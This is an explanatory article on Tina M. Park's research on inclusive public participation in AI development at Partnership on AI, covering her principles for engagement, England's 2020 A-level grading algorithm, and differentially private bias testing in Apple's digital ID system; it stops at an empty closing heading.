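# Tina M. Park on inclusive public participation in AI development at Partnership on AI

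## Who is Tina M. Park, and whose voices did she find missing from AI development?

Tina M. Park is a sociologist who studies how AI systems affect workers, communities of colour and other groups with little say over technology. She spent several years at Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups to produce guidance on responsible AI. Since May 2026 she has directed Upturn, an American civil rights organisation that works on technology. At PAI she argued that people affected by an AI system should help shape it, and that a company can ask for their opinions without giving them any influence.

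### Career

Park came to AI from the study of cities and race. She earned a bachelor's degree in political science at UCLA, a master's in urban planning at New York University and a doctorate in sociology at Brown University. An early staff biography from Partnership on AI lists research on house prices during the Great Recession, consulting on real estate development, and scholarship on how sociologists design their studies of race and racism. She draws on some of this background in her writing on AI, where she borrows from street design and treats public consultation as something that planners, teachers and health workers had struggled with for decades before software companies took it up.

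By November 2020, Park was the research fellow on "Methods for Inclusion", a Partnership on AI (PAI) project on how AI developers could work with people they don't usually work with. The undated *Welcoming New Team Members and Roles at PAI* announced her as Head of Inclusive Research and Design. She held that post by 27 March 2023, when she was due to speak at an online session co-hosted by the Global Democracy Coalition. While at PAI, she wrote four principles for ethical engagement, co-wrote a white paper on demographic data and bias testing, and led the staff side of an expert task force and the writing of *Guidance for Inclusive AI*.

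Her later biographies don't say when she left Partnership on AI (PAI). PAI still quoted her as head of the programme when it launched the Guidance, which its list of announcements dates to 24 April 2025. By the time Upturn (2026) named her its next executive director a year later, she had worked with three other organisations. She contributed to the Luddite Lab Resource Hub, a project of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) that DAIR says supplies unions and organisers with material for fighting AI and automation at work. She advised REAL ML on strategy. She also did research for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, on how the insurance industry influences AI. Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* mentions that she and Miranda Bogen submitted that work to NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, so she probably left PAI during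 2025.

She started at Upturn on 11 May 2026, succeeding Harlan Yu, who co-founded it in 2011. At PAI she wrote mostly for practitioners inside companies, whereas Upturn's research on tenant screening, hiring discrimination and police surveillance informs policy and lawsuits. In her statement on the appointment, she spoke of holding "powerful interests" accountable for the harm digital technologies do.

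### Partnership on AI and its funders

Representatives of technology companies, civil society organisations and universities founded PAI, and the first multi-year grants came from Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts corporate money at 53% of revenue and philanthropy at 47%. An older version of the PAI website listed the MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations as donors, and in May 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund. Its partners include companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

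Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out rules meant to keep PAI's funders at a distance. Every for-profit partner contributes annually, but the main corporate money goes to general running costs and comes with no instructions about particular programmes. The bylaws require as many directors from nonprofits as from companies. Directors approve the overall research strategy but have no say over a project's findings. If PAI follows these rules, a single company would find it hard to rewrite a report. The rules do less about PAI's general dependence on corporate money. An organisation that gets half its income from companies has a reason to write guidance that companies will tolerate, however many board seats nonprofits hold.

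Partnership on AI (PAI) writes rules for consulting the public partly because its members asked for them. In *Methods for Inclusion* (2020), Park and her PAI colleague Jingying Yang recall that teams across the partnership had long wanted more input from marginalized communities, and that the researchers behind ABOUT ML, a PAI project on documenting machine learning systems, pushed the organisation to look past the "usual suspects". PAI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) lists companies' own motives, which include better products, more market share, a better reputation and the personal convictions of staff. It also notes that publicising engagement can be "an easy win" with the public. Of these motives, only staff convictions have much to do with fairness, and none requires a company to give up control. Park's early writing is largely about this gap between having reasons to consult the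 public and giving up control.

### Whom developers ask

Technology companies mostly learn about the public through user experience research, the study of how people use a product and what they like or dislike about it. Researchers usually recruit existing or likely users and, as Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* explains, tend to concentrate on the largest group to find the "average" user. The guidance recommends seeking out atypical users instead, including people who face criminal penalties for who they are, such as gay people in countries that outlaw same-sex relationships. This research also often starts too late, when the design is nearly finished or the product is already on sale.

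Park (2022) notes in *Making AI Inclusive* that user experience researchers are far more likely than their colleagues to be trained to identify whom a system might affect. But they often join projects late, and may not know how the model works in detail or have the authority to change it. So the employees best placed to say who is missing can often do little about it.

In participatory design, a tradition dating from the 1970s, the people who will live with a technology help to design it. There is no standard procedure for choosing these people, and in practice whoever runs the project picks them. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) describes practitioners inventing activities to suit each place. These activities differ widely in how deeply they involve a community and how much its members influence the final decision. The paper treats this local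 flexibility as the strength of the approach, but warns that it also allows "pseudo-participation", where an organisation uses the methods without giving participants any influence.

Park names two groups that these habits tend to miss. The first is impacted non-users, people who are affected by an AI system but are neither its users nor its customers. Her example is the algorithm that determined UK students' grades in 2020 for A-levels, the main school-leaving qualification in England. The system's user was Ofqual, the exam regulator, and the students were impacted non-users. A researcher who followed the ordinary rule of interviewing users would have talked to officials at Ofqual and to none of the students whose university places depended on the result.

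The other group is socially marginalized communities. The guidance for newcomers defines them as people whose experiences differ from those of the majority, or of the average user or customer, because of structured inequality, for instance over race, gender, disability or sexuality. The companion web page describes them as groups that political, social and institutional decision-makers have long overlooked. These definitions cover much the same people but suggest different remedies. If the problem is that people differ from the average customer, a company can fix it with a wider sample, but that wouldn't fix a lack of power.

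Impacted non-users and marginalized communities overlap but are not the same. Whether someone is an impacted non-user depends on the system, while marginalization depends on a group's standing in society. A-level students as a whole were not a marginalized community, though some of them belonged to one. A blind person who relies on an AI tool to read documents aloud is a user, but the development team may not have consulted any blind people.

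### Participation without inclusion

Park and Yang observe that companies routinely consult people through beta tests and focus groups, yet the people most at risk of harm rarely have a part in development. Their explanation starts with a distinction between participation and inclusion. Participation means getting other people involved, and it leaves open who they are, how long they stay and what their involvement is for. The only value behind it is the belief that more input makes a better product. A company that thinks this way will measure success by the number of people it consulted, and it can consult a lot of people without hearing from anyone new.

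They define inclusion as integrating people into a group so that those with different backgrounds and kinds of expertise have the power to make decisions there. To meet this much more demanding standard, a developer has to specify how an outsider's view will inform decisions, and ideally make the outsider one of the decision-makers. The developer also has to accept non-technical experience as expertise and build enough trust that people will contradict what the team already believes.

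Park and Yang argue that not everyone who wants to participate can, although discussions of participation tend to assume otherwise. They give several causes of exclusion: teams may not know whom they have overlooked, old practices carry old prejudices, and some institutions have policies designed to keep certain people out. A public invitation removes none of these barriers, so developers who want to include the missing people have to make special arrangements for them.

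Their evidence comes from a 2019 trial that PAI ran with the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, which had developed a method called Diverse Voices for bringing seldom-consulted groups into technology policy. Three panels met in Seattle to review the first draft of PAI's ABOUT ML report. The panellists were "experiential experts", people whose knowledge comes from life and work rather than formal training, and the method requires that they be paid. Park and Yang credit the method with identifying possible harms and uses that the drafters of such documents had not considered, and with using excluded groups' knowledge to help prevent future harm.

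Park and Yang also found that the method takes a lot of time and money and does not suit every stage of a project. More seriously, it cannot guarantee that the finished product will reflect what the panels said, because the project's leaders can listen to the panelists and pay them without changing anything. They do not blame the Tech Policy Lab for this weakness, which would remain in any consultation, however respectful, where one side keeps all the authority. This was a single trial, in one city, on a policy document rather than a product. Park and Yang give no examples of comments that PAI adopted or rejected, so a reader cannot tell how often the panels led to changes.

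The post gives an incomplete account of why companies struggle, and that seems to have been understood at the time. Methods for Inclusion aimed partly to find out what barriers and incentives developers and communities face, and the post ends with a call for developers and community advocates to join a study. The project would also collect participatory practices from fields such as public health and urban planning, and write case studies of companies that had tried them. The case studies were to cover "the improvements experienced by companies as a result", wording that assumes there would be improvements.

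### The 2021 case for inclusion

In April 2021 Park published *Paving an Intentional Path Towards Inclusion in AI Development*, a longer version of the post that reuses much of it, with more on why inclusion matters. It appeared in *AI Principles to Practice*, a report that Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo introduced for a Japanese audience.

Park gives three reasons for inclusion. First, inclusive products reach more customers. A PlayStation controller that works for people with limited use of their hands, for example, brings in players who could not otherwise play. Second, designing for excluded people can also help everyone else. Her example is the curb cut, the small ramp from pavement to street that American disability activists fought for and that now helps anyone with a pushchair or a suitcase. Third, and more important to her, including people of different races, genders and abilities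 can reduce the harm that AI systems do to already disadvantaged groups.

Her main example of harm is the software that Twitter used to crop photographs, which favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the system for bias and had tried to diversify its staff, but it missed the fault until a user noticed it two years after the software went live. Women in AI research had complained in 2019 that the previews cut off women's heads and centred on their chests. One of them, Anima Anandkumar, wrote in a post that Park cites that many men in the field had accused her of making the problem up.

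The case is good evidence that outsiders can see faults that a company's own tests miss. It is weaker evidence for organised consultation, because users caught the problem in public, after release, and without any invitation from Twitter. An advisory panel two years earlier might or might not have found it. The episode does support a point that Park adds to her 2020 list of causes, that exclusion can persist among a diverse group of employees or users if those with authority dismiss what the others say.

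She is also blunter than before about how organisations can misuse participation. They can use it to extract work without pay or credit, or to legitimise the status quo by gathering input that never affects the outcome and keeping a firm line between the people who matter to a decision and those who don't. On the second danger she cites, among other works, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 report by MSI Integrity on multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and civil society groups work together on standards for corporate conduct. PAI, her employer, resembles those initiatives closely enough that the criticism applies to it too, though she does not draw the connection.

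Park writes that the people harmed by exclusion may change from project to project, so there is no fixed list of missing voices. She also writes that developers have to look beyond their own country, because software built in Japan may end up in Nairobi or Brazil. As an example of prejudice that crosses borders, she cites Dalit engineers, from the lowest caste in India's social hierarchy, who alleged that higher-caste interviewers had made it hard for them to get jobs outside India. Training sets, like meetings, can also leave people out.

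Park's remedies are mostly changes within companies. She wants them to audit themselves for barriers, teach developers some history and social science, and build inclusion work into oversight and promotion so that it does not depend on a few committed employees. She also suggests protecting whistleblowers and rewarding staff who stop the release of a harmful feature. She wants excluded people to have "intentional pathways" for contributing to design. This is vaguer than her definition of inclusion, under which outsiders have the power to make decisions. In the piece, she does not specify which decisions a company should hand over or what would make it do so.

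## What do Park's four principles ask of AI developers?

PAI published *Making AI Inclusive* on 20 July 2022, mainly for people who build AI systems. In it, Park sets out four principles and three recommendations, but no step-by-step method. She thought the field first had to agree on what inclusion was for, because advocates and companies mean different things by the word and are then disappointed in each other. She writes that most teams that consult the public want to widen the market for a product and avoid the more obvious harms of biased algorithms, and that few set out to free or compensate oppressed communities.

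### The interviews behind the paper

Park draws on nearly 70 interviews with AI practitioners and researchers, over a third of whom worked outside the US, the EU, the UK and Canada. She also reviewed research on public engagement from several disciplines and held discussions with industry experts. She drew on separate interviews with advocates for social equity and diversity to write the recommendations.

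PAI put out an open call for people who believed they already used participatory practices in AI work. Respondents included engineers, user experience researchers and change management consultants. This is a sensible way to find out what obstructs people who want to involve the public. Most interviewees said their interest came from a personal commitment to social equity, but that commitment made a difference only where their employer provided material support, which for-profit companies often failed to do. Some were frustrated by the time they spent persuading managers that public input was worthwhile. Since even people committed to participation struggled, a lack of goodwill among developers can't be the only obstacle.

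The sample doesn't show how common participatory practice is or what indifferent developers think of it, because a call for volunteers of this kind was likely to attract people who care about equity. Practitioners also can't reliably report whether the people they consulted felt heard. Their outlook may differ from the public's in other ways. In the survey behind *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), practitioners were more optimistic about AI than members of the public were.

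The original PDF attributes these findings to a "forthcoming" study, *Towards An Inclusive AI*, which seems never to have been published. The web version of Park's paper drops the word "forthcoming" without adding a reference, and the programme history on Partnership on AI's *Inclusive Research & Design* page lists the white paper but no separate study. Readers therefore can't see the interview questions or check how many people gave each answer, and have to judge the principles mostly by their reasoning and the earlier scholarship that Park cites.

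### The four principles

The first principle is that all participation is a form of labour that developers should recognise. Park defines participation as any direct or indirect contribution to creating, developing, deploying or sustaining an AI system, which includes both attending a design workshop and having one's holiday photographs end up in a training set. She argues that AI systems need large amounts of data, which the public supplies, so part of their value comes from the public's work. She concludes that developers owe contributors "active consent", which means asking people, letting them opt out, and offering compensation to those who take part. People could then also withdraw from a system they found harmful.

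She takes this formula from Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), whose *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* gives more detail on what it would involve. They note that image classifiers depend on ImageNet, a dataset of millions of pictures that photographers took, web designers put online and crowdworkers labelled. People also improve AI systems, often without consent, acknowledgement or pay, when they move around with Google Maps open or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Sloane and colleagues suggest a notice on Google Maps about how Google uses this data, an alternative to the puzzles, proper support for content moderators and fair pay for crowdworkers.

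Under the second principle, developers must address power asymmetries, the gaps between those who control information and decisions and those whom they consult. Members of the public can rarely see proprietary information or make major decisions at an AI company. They depend for access on developers, who may lack the authority to grant it. Some people also have historical reasons to doubt that a company will take their opinions seriously. Park writes that Black Americans, for example, know well how others have profited from their bodies and labour. She cites research on how African Americans' views of medical research were affected by the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades.

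These doubts remain even when a researcher is friendly and respectful, because racism and misogyny will probably still affect the relationship. Parity on race alone or gender alone is also not enough. Park wants policies that reduce the differences in power, so that developers move from "building for" people to "building with" them. She does not say what the policies should contain, though her planning questions, discussed below, give some idea.

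The third principle is that inclusion "can" enter at every stage of development, a weaker wording than that of the neighbouring principles, which state what developers "must" do. If a team consults people late, they can comment on the product but can no longer question whether it should be built. In the most thorough version, a developer forms a long relationship with a community and lets it direct the purpose of the project. Park concedes that most practitioners, especially those working on commercial products, are unlikely to go that far. She asks them instead to notice when they are not gathering input and deal with the problems that may follow.

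Finally, developers must integrate inclusion with the other usual principles of responsible AI, such as transparency, accountability, privacy, reliability and fairness. Companies often treat these separately. Park gives the example of transparency. A company may publish documentation about its model, but this does little for responsible development if only engineers can understand it, or if the people harmed cannot hold the company to account. Under this principle, a team could not consider its transparency work finished until it knew that outsiders could read and use the documents.

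### Recommendations and their limits

Park makes three recommendations and explains how each might fail. The first is to set aside time and money. Park wants companies to create jobs for managing relationships with communities, hire people from fields such as anthropology, disability studies and community organising, and leave time in the development schedule to gather and use what people say. But more staff and consultation may change little if the team cannot act on the results. She argues that where community members do not make decisions themselves, the employees who deal with them need the authority to act in their interests.

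Without that authority, outsiders will probably see the exercise as participant washing, which Park defines as exaggerating minimal engagement to make an organisation look more inclusive and civic-minded than it is. She presents this as a risk to how the public sees the company. But by her definition, a company that advertises consultations it ignores is participant washing even if nobody notices.

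The second recommendation is to plan for inclusion before development begins, preferably with a separate plan for each project. Park admits that small organisations may lack the resources, that staff may not understand or follow the plan, and that no ready-made guidelines existed. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a paper on recruitment for participatory AI, reports that clear standards were still missing three years later and that practitioners find some communities hard to recruit. Partnership on AI has tried to provide such guidance itself, with contributions from a task force it convened in 2023.

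Her third recommendation is to train all staff in how inclusion relates to the rest of responsible AI and in the different aims of participatory methods. If the training is voluntary, the people least interested in it can skip it, so she asks senior managers to promote it. But many developers work alone or in start-ups, with no employer to train them, and no-code tools have added to their number.

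### The A-level algorithm

Park mentions England's 2020 A-level algorithm only in a footnote, to define impacted non-users. She does not apply her planning questions to it, so the answers below are not hers. The algorithm was a statistical model rather than a modern AI product, but the official records are unusually complete, and the statistics regulator that reviewed the episode considers its lessons applicable to AI too.

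In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had teachers estimate the grade each student would have achieved and rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that it did not use the estimates alone because they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year, and because some schools had been more generous than others. Instead, Ofqual used a model that predicted the spread of grades at each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how the new students' earlier attainment differed from that of previous years' students. The teachers' rankings determined where each student fell within that spread. For very small groups, where no statistical model was reliable, teachers'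 estimates counted for more.

Students received their results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model had lowered the teacher's grade for 39.1% of 718,276 A-level entries, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Of 274,566 students, 177,196, nearly two-thirds, had at least one grade lowered and none raised. After a public outcry, students were told on 17 August that they would all get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

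Park's first planning question is who may be affected but does not usually get consulted. The students most exposed were probably strong candidates at schools with weak past results. Ofqual (2020) had also decided that the model should ignore trends of improvement, because of the risk of unfairness, so a school's recent progress did not count. The figures don't support the more obvious answer, disadvantaged students, very well. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against students from poorer backgrounds or with legally protected characteristics. Its *Annex Q* (2020) shows adjustments of similar size across socio-economic groups overall, with better-off students losing more at the top grades and poorer students losing more lower down.

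School size also mattered. About 8% of A-level entries at independent schools fell into the small groups that kept their teachers' grades, compared with 0.6% at sixth form colleges, which teach large numbers of 16- to 18-year-olds. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth form colleges. A developer working from a standard list of marginalized groups could easily have missed the students in big colleges, because their disadvantage came from the model's design.

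The second question is about power. Ministers set the objective, Ofqual chose the method, and universities decided on places on results day. Students could not sit the exam, and they could not see the full method until that day. Teachers had some influence through their estimates and rankings, but none over how the model would use them.

On resources, Ofqual had less than five months, during a lockdown, so it could not have built a long partnership with students, but it might have been able to hold a few online panels. It had already tested its models on data from earlier years, and could have shown students invented but realistic cases, such as the best student in ten years at a school that had never had an A*.

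The fourth question is when people should be involved and whether they can change the timing. Ofqual consulted the public in the spring, and 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of its model. But people can easily agree that grades should be fair and consistent before they see how this affects individual students. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) finds that where the UK's exam regulators tested public acceptability, they concentrated on the process for calculating grades and neglected its impact on individuals. A better time to consult the public would have been between June, when schools had submitted their estimates, and August. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) had supported keeping the model secret because teachers might adjust their estimates to suit a published model, and outsiders might circulate confusing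 predictions. The first reason no longer applied once the estimates were in.

Recognition, the fifth question, is hard to apply to this case. Under Park's broad definition, everyone who had sat an A-level at a 2020 candidate's school in the years the model used was a participant, since their results helped to set the new grades. Nobody would seriously propose paying them all, and letting them withdraw their results would make the model less accurate for everyone else. It would have been simple to pay and credit students for sitting on a panel. The 2020 candidates could not opt out of the model that summer, though they could take exams in the autumn.

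The last question is how people can hold the organisation accountable for harm. Ofqual relied on appeals to catch errors. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that regulators had done little human review of individual results beforehand, and considered the resulting complaints predictable. Students got redress through public pressure, which worked within days because hundreds of thousands of them were affected at once. People harmed by a less visible system can't count on that. The review also recommended making clear who is responsible for what when a minister commissions a model and officials build it.

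The planning questions would have helped Ofqual focus on the right problems, mainly because it would have had to consider what the model would do to particular students. They wouldn't have resolved the conflict between trusting each teacher and treating schools alike. The eventual remedy also had drawbacks. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, and students with cautious teachers were at a disadvantage to students with generous ones.

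### Consent and pay at the scale of training data

The problem with recognition in the A-level case is much worse for systems that learn from the open web. If every post, photograph and click is work, a developer would have to find, ask and pay a huge number of people, most of whom do not know they have contributed. Park replies that suitable recognition can depend on how passive the contribution is, what it is for and how much expertise it takes. A developer would owe more to a nurse who spends weeks labelling medical records than to the writer of an old forum post. Park does not say how much more, or whether the forum writer is owed anything.

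A sliding scale works better for pay than for consent, because a payment can be reduced almost to nothing while a person has either agreed or not. Developers could offer passive contributors only an opt-out, but the formula Park adopts begins with asking for their consent.

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, studied this problem by interviewing 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Their "secondary stakeholders" are people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one, such as volunteer moderators whose forums supply training data. In their ladder of meaningful participation, people must first be informed, then be able to consent, and then have agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. The practitioners they interviewed could manage these steps in a workshop or a research study, but not with large datasets. One researcher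 wrote public articles about language models, hoping to inform the people whose data she used, but could not tell whether the articles reached them.

The interviews also suggest that the difficulty comes partly from platforms' choices. The same researcher thought individual consent would be possible if platforms let each user opt in or out. A volunteer moderator said she could only leave her community or accept the use of her data, and that companies would not offer another option because no law required it. By contrast, a mental health specialist who labelled therapy sessions for an AI company could refuse the ones she found too distressing. The objection is therefore stronger for developers who use data gathered by others than for the platforms that gather it. Twelve interviews can't establish that consent would work on this scale, and Ajmani and colleagues do not claim that they do. They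 conclude that the ideals are structurally unachievable at present and look to regulation and platform redesign, which most of Park's readers don't control.

### "Building with" the public inside a company

Park's second principle requires developers to address the imbalance of power. But she concedes that commercial teams will rarely develop products jointly with communities, and in her third principle she accepts that most developers will keep the power to decide what they build.

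Sloane and colleagues are more pessimistic about companies. They distinguish short-term consultation, in which experts design *for* a group, from "participation as justice", in which designers and communities work together over the long term. They consider "design justice" almost an oxymoron in a corporate setting, because machine learning businesses depend on extracting data and profit. They also see a conflict between participation and growth, because a company may consult people in one place early on and then sell the product in many others, where the original advice may not apply and nobody has budgeted for asking again. Park cites their paper for its account of consent and the importance of social context, but does not address their argument about growth.

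In practice the two papers are closer than this suggests. Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations where nothing longer is feasible, provided that organisers design them for the setting and gather the right information from the right people. Park says that individual advocates cannot change the field and that organisations must alter how they work. Her most specific answer to the problem of power is an employee with authority to act for the community. This could give outsiders some influence over a product without making them joint owners, but the company could still overrule or dismiss the employee. Park gives no example of a company that has granted anyone this authority.

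## Can a company test for bias across groups without harming the people it counts?

A company usually needs demographic data, such as people's age, sex, race or ethnicity, to find out whether an AI system works worse for some groups than for others. An employer that screens CVs with software can't tell whether the software rejects too many women unless it knows which applicants are women. But collecting this information can harm the same people the test is meant to protect. *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper by Sarah Villeneuve, Park and Eliza McCullough, who were colleagues at PAI, examines a technical response to this problem that Apple was using for digital identity cards. PAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) dates the paper to December 2023.

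### The risks of counting and of not counting

Removing names from a dataset does little to hide the people in it. In 1997 the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous medical records by matching gender, postcode and date of birth with the public voter roll. According to NIST (2023), the US government's standards institute, she found that those three details single out 87% of the US population.

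Collecting data can also harm people even if the data never leaks. A form that offers only "man" and "woman" miscounts anyone who is neither, and software that guesses race from a photograph may record a light-skinned Asian person as white. Organisations also reuse data for purposes that people never agreed to. Villeneuve and colleagues give the example of a risk assessment tool that the US government built to guide programmes against reoffending and then used in decisions about prison transfers, with racially unequal results. A company that seeks ever more detailed data for its fairness tests may watch marginalized people more closely than everyone else.

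Some companies avoid demographic data altogether, which critics call "fairness through unawareness". This leaves any discrimination in place and makes it harder to prove. Avoiding the data can also suit a company, because it may face legal trouble if it discovers bias and has no plan to correct it. In most cases, US law bars lenders from collecting demographic data but still requires them to avoid discriminating. Marginalized communities have argued for collection because they need figures to show that discrimination exists.

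### Apple's test and PAI's workshops

In 2022 Apple released IDs in Wallet, which lets iPhone users in some US states keep a digital copy of their driving licence or state identity card. Apple says the user photographs the card, takes a selfie and makes a series of head or facial movements, and the state then approves or rejects the request. If any of these checks worked less well for, say, older people or people with darker skin, they would find it harder to get a digital ID.

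At the end of the set-up, Apple asks users to share details such as age range or sex so that it can compare outcomes across groups. Sharing is optional, users can stop at any time, and Apple can use the data for 90 days. Apple's *IDs in Wallet & Privacy*, a notice dated 12 December 2025, lists age, sex, apparent skin tone and, where available, race or ethnicity, along with the state's decision. Either the test has grown since PAI described it, or PAI's two examples were only part of it.

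The timing of the request may distort the results. Anyone who gives up before reaching the screen, perhaps because the phone keeps rejecting their selfie, is never asked, so the comparison may leave out some of the people for whom the checks work worst.

PAI used Apple's case as the basis for two three-hour online workshops with 38 experts in total. They came from companies, universities and civil society groups, and specialised in subjects such as disability, race, gender, data privacy and algorithmic fairness. They discussed how to choose demographic categories, what part consent should play, and whether the technique could be both private and accurate for every group. PAI also reviewed earlier research and spoke to Apple staff every week.

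### How the technique works

Apple's technique, differentially private federated statistics, combines two ideas. Federated statistics leaves each person's data on their own device, which does the calculation and sends back only a result. Differential privacy adds random noise, which limits how much anyone can infer about a single person from the output.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many users over 65 the state has turned down. The analyst sends this query to every participating phone. Each phone computes a yes or no from its own data and sometimes changes the answer at random before sending it. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation can add up the reports without letting the server read any single one. The analyst sees only the total and corrects it for the likely number of false answers.

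Without added noise, results could expose a person even if the raw data never left the phone. An analyst who could send unlimited exact queries could keep narrowing them until only one device matched.

Epsilon (ε), or the privacy budget, sets how much a result may depend on any one person. NIST gives the formal definition. Let M be a randomised procedure, D₁ and D₂ any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if

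Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can therefore multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 55 when ε is 4. The ε values of successive queries add up, so ten queries at 0.1 each have a total ε of 1.

When epsilon is 0, e^ε is 1, and any given result is equally likely whatever the data. *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) calls this perfect privacy, but the output then carries no information about the data. The white paper's rough scale rates an epsilon of "0 or 1" as highly private, 2 to 10 as giving some privacy, and anything above 10 as giving little or none. The scale groups 0 with 1, although a company with enough users could run a bias test at 1 but not at 0. NIST also treats values up to 1 as strong protection in most cases, and notes that many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, whose effect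 on privacy depends heavily on the situation.

A company can add the noise centrally or on each device. *DP-Cryptography* (2020) illustrates the difference with a survey on illegal drug use. In the central version, a trusted organisation collects everyone's true answers, counts the drug users and adds noise to the count. In the local version, respondents randomise their own answers, so they don't have to trust the organisation with the truth. Villeneuve and colleagues recommend the local version, preferably with secure aggregation. Apple says its protection applies before the information leaves the device. The local version is less accurate, because a total from 500 phones includes noise added 500 times instead of once.

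The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, an early form of local noise, for survey interviews in 1965. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) works through a version for the question "Have you ever cheated on an exam?" Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails they flip again, and say yes for heads and no for tails. A cheater says yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

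### A small group in a noisy count

Villeneuve and colleagues mention an imaginary population of 500 people, 20 of whom belong to a small religious sect. They do no arithmetic with it, so the calculation below is not theirs. It also doesn't use Apple's settings, which the white paper and Apple's privacy pages don't give.

Suppose a query goes to all 500 phones to find out whether each owner belongs to the sect. Each phone sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. For epsilon to be the exact limit, p/(1 − p) must equal e^ε, so p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is the two-answer case of a formula in *Utility-Preserving Privacy Mechanisms for Counting Queries* (2019).

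At an epsilon of 1, each phone sends the true answer 73% of the time. The analyst should expect about 144 yeses, 15 from members and 129 from people outside the sect. If the sect had no members, the total would be only about nine lower, and chance alone typically moves it by about ten.

To estimate the size of the group, the analyst subtracts the expected false yeses, 500(1 − p), from the number of yeses and divides the remainder by 2p − 1. The standard error, the estimate's typical distance from the truth, is √(500p(1 − p))/(2p − 1). The table's figures for central noise are based on the usual method of adding a random number from a Laplace distribution, which gives a standard error of √2/ε.

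| Epsilon | Chance that a phone reports the truth | Standard error, noise on each phone | Standard error, central noise | Chance that a phone reporting "yes" belongs to a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no estimate possible | no estimate possible | 4% |
| 1 | 73% | 21 people | 1.4 people | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 10 people | 0.7 people | 24% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 people | 0.4 people | 69% |

With local noise and an epsilon of 1, the error is larger than the group, so strong privacy can hide the group completely. An epsilon of 4 makes the group visible but protects its members much less. Someone who obtained one phone's "yes" would have good reason to think its owner belonged to the sect. Secure aggregation helps here because it hides individual reports.

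A bias test is harder than this count because the company also has to know how many members the state rejected. If two queries split a budget of 1 equally, the standard error of each rises to about 44 people. A rejection rate based on 20 people would be unreliable even without noise.

More users would make the estimate more precise. With 50,000 phones and 2,000 members, the standard error at an epsilon of 1 is about 215, or 11% of the group. *Differentially private quantum sensor networks* (2026) summarises the standard results, which show that error falls in proportion to the number of participants with central noise, but only to its square root with local noise. A company as large as Apple can therefore measure groups that a start-up could not, though it may still struggle with a rare group in a small state.

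### What the experts advised

The workshop participants concluded that protecting privacy during data collection is not enough to address algorithmic bias, or even all the risks of collecting the data. Adding noise to the data conceals who gave an answer, but it doesn't help people whose identity is missing from the form or whose idea of fair treatment differs from the company's.

They wanted companies to define fairness before choosing a statistic, involve users and affected communities in writing the definition, and publish it. One common statistical test is the 80% rule, under which a system passes if the least successful group does at least 80% as well as the most successful. An identity check that approved 95% of white applicants and 77% of Black applicants would pass. A company that relied on this rule alone could not honestly claim its system was fair to everyone.

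The white paper treats official lists of demographic categories, such as those in the US census, as a starting point and recommends research into how communities describe themselves. Privacy technology can help, since people may answer more openly if nobody can trace their answers to them. Apple's current test makes little use of that advantage because it takes details from the licence or state ID, along with the state's categories, and estimates skin tone from the selfie. Villeneuve and colleagues recommend that companies inferring such traits let people identify themselves or check the result. Apple lets users review the information in their settings, but its notice doesn't mention a way to correct it.

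Someone also has to decide which queries the phones will answer. Separate queries about sex and race could both miss a fault that mainly affects Black women. The paper recommends writing queries with community groups and specialists from several disciplines. It also suggests a single privacy limit for all of a company's queries in a month, so that the company can't gradually reduce people's privacy through repeated queries.

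How long a company keeps data involves a similar trade-off. If it keeps data for two years, it can query the same person repeatedly, perhaps long after they have forgotten agreeing to it. If it keeps data for 30 days, few members of a small group may be sharing at once. The authors use the sect as an example, writing that all 20 members would have to consent in the same period to "exceed the privacy budget threshold". This is confusing, because epsilon is not a minimum number of people. But the problem is real, because if only eight of the 20 are sharing data in a given month, the noise hides them more easily.

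The authors advise putting the needs of those most at risk of algorithmic harm ahead of the majority's when setting epsilon. But the same people are often also most at risk from exposure, and the two risks call for opposite settings, so the advice doesn't fully settle the choice. They accept that no universal standard exists and that a small group may prefer a higher epsilon in return for an accurate count. That is a good reason to ask the group, though its members may disagree and the company would have to explain epsilon to them first. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* lists a variant that gives each user a personal setting, which would accommodate such disagreements but is complex to manage.

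### The missing users and Apple's part in the study

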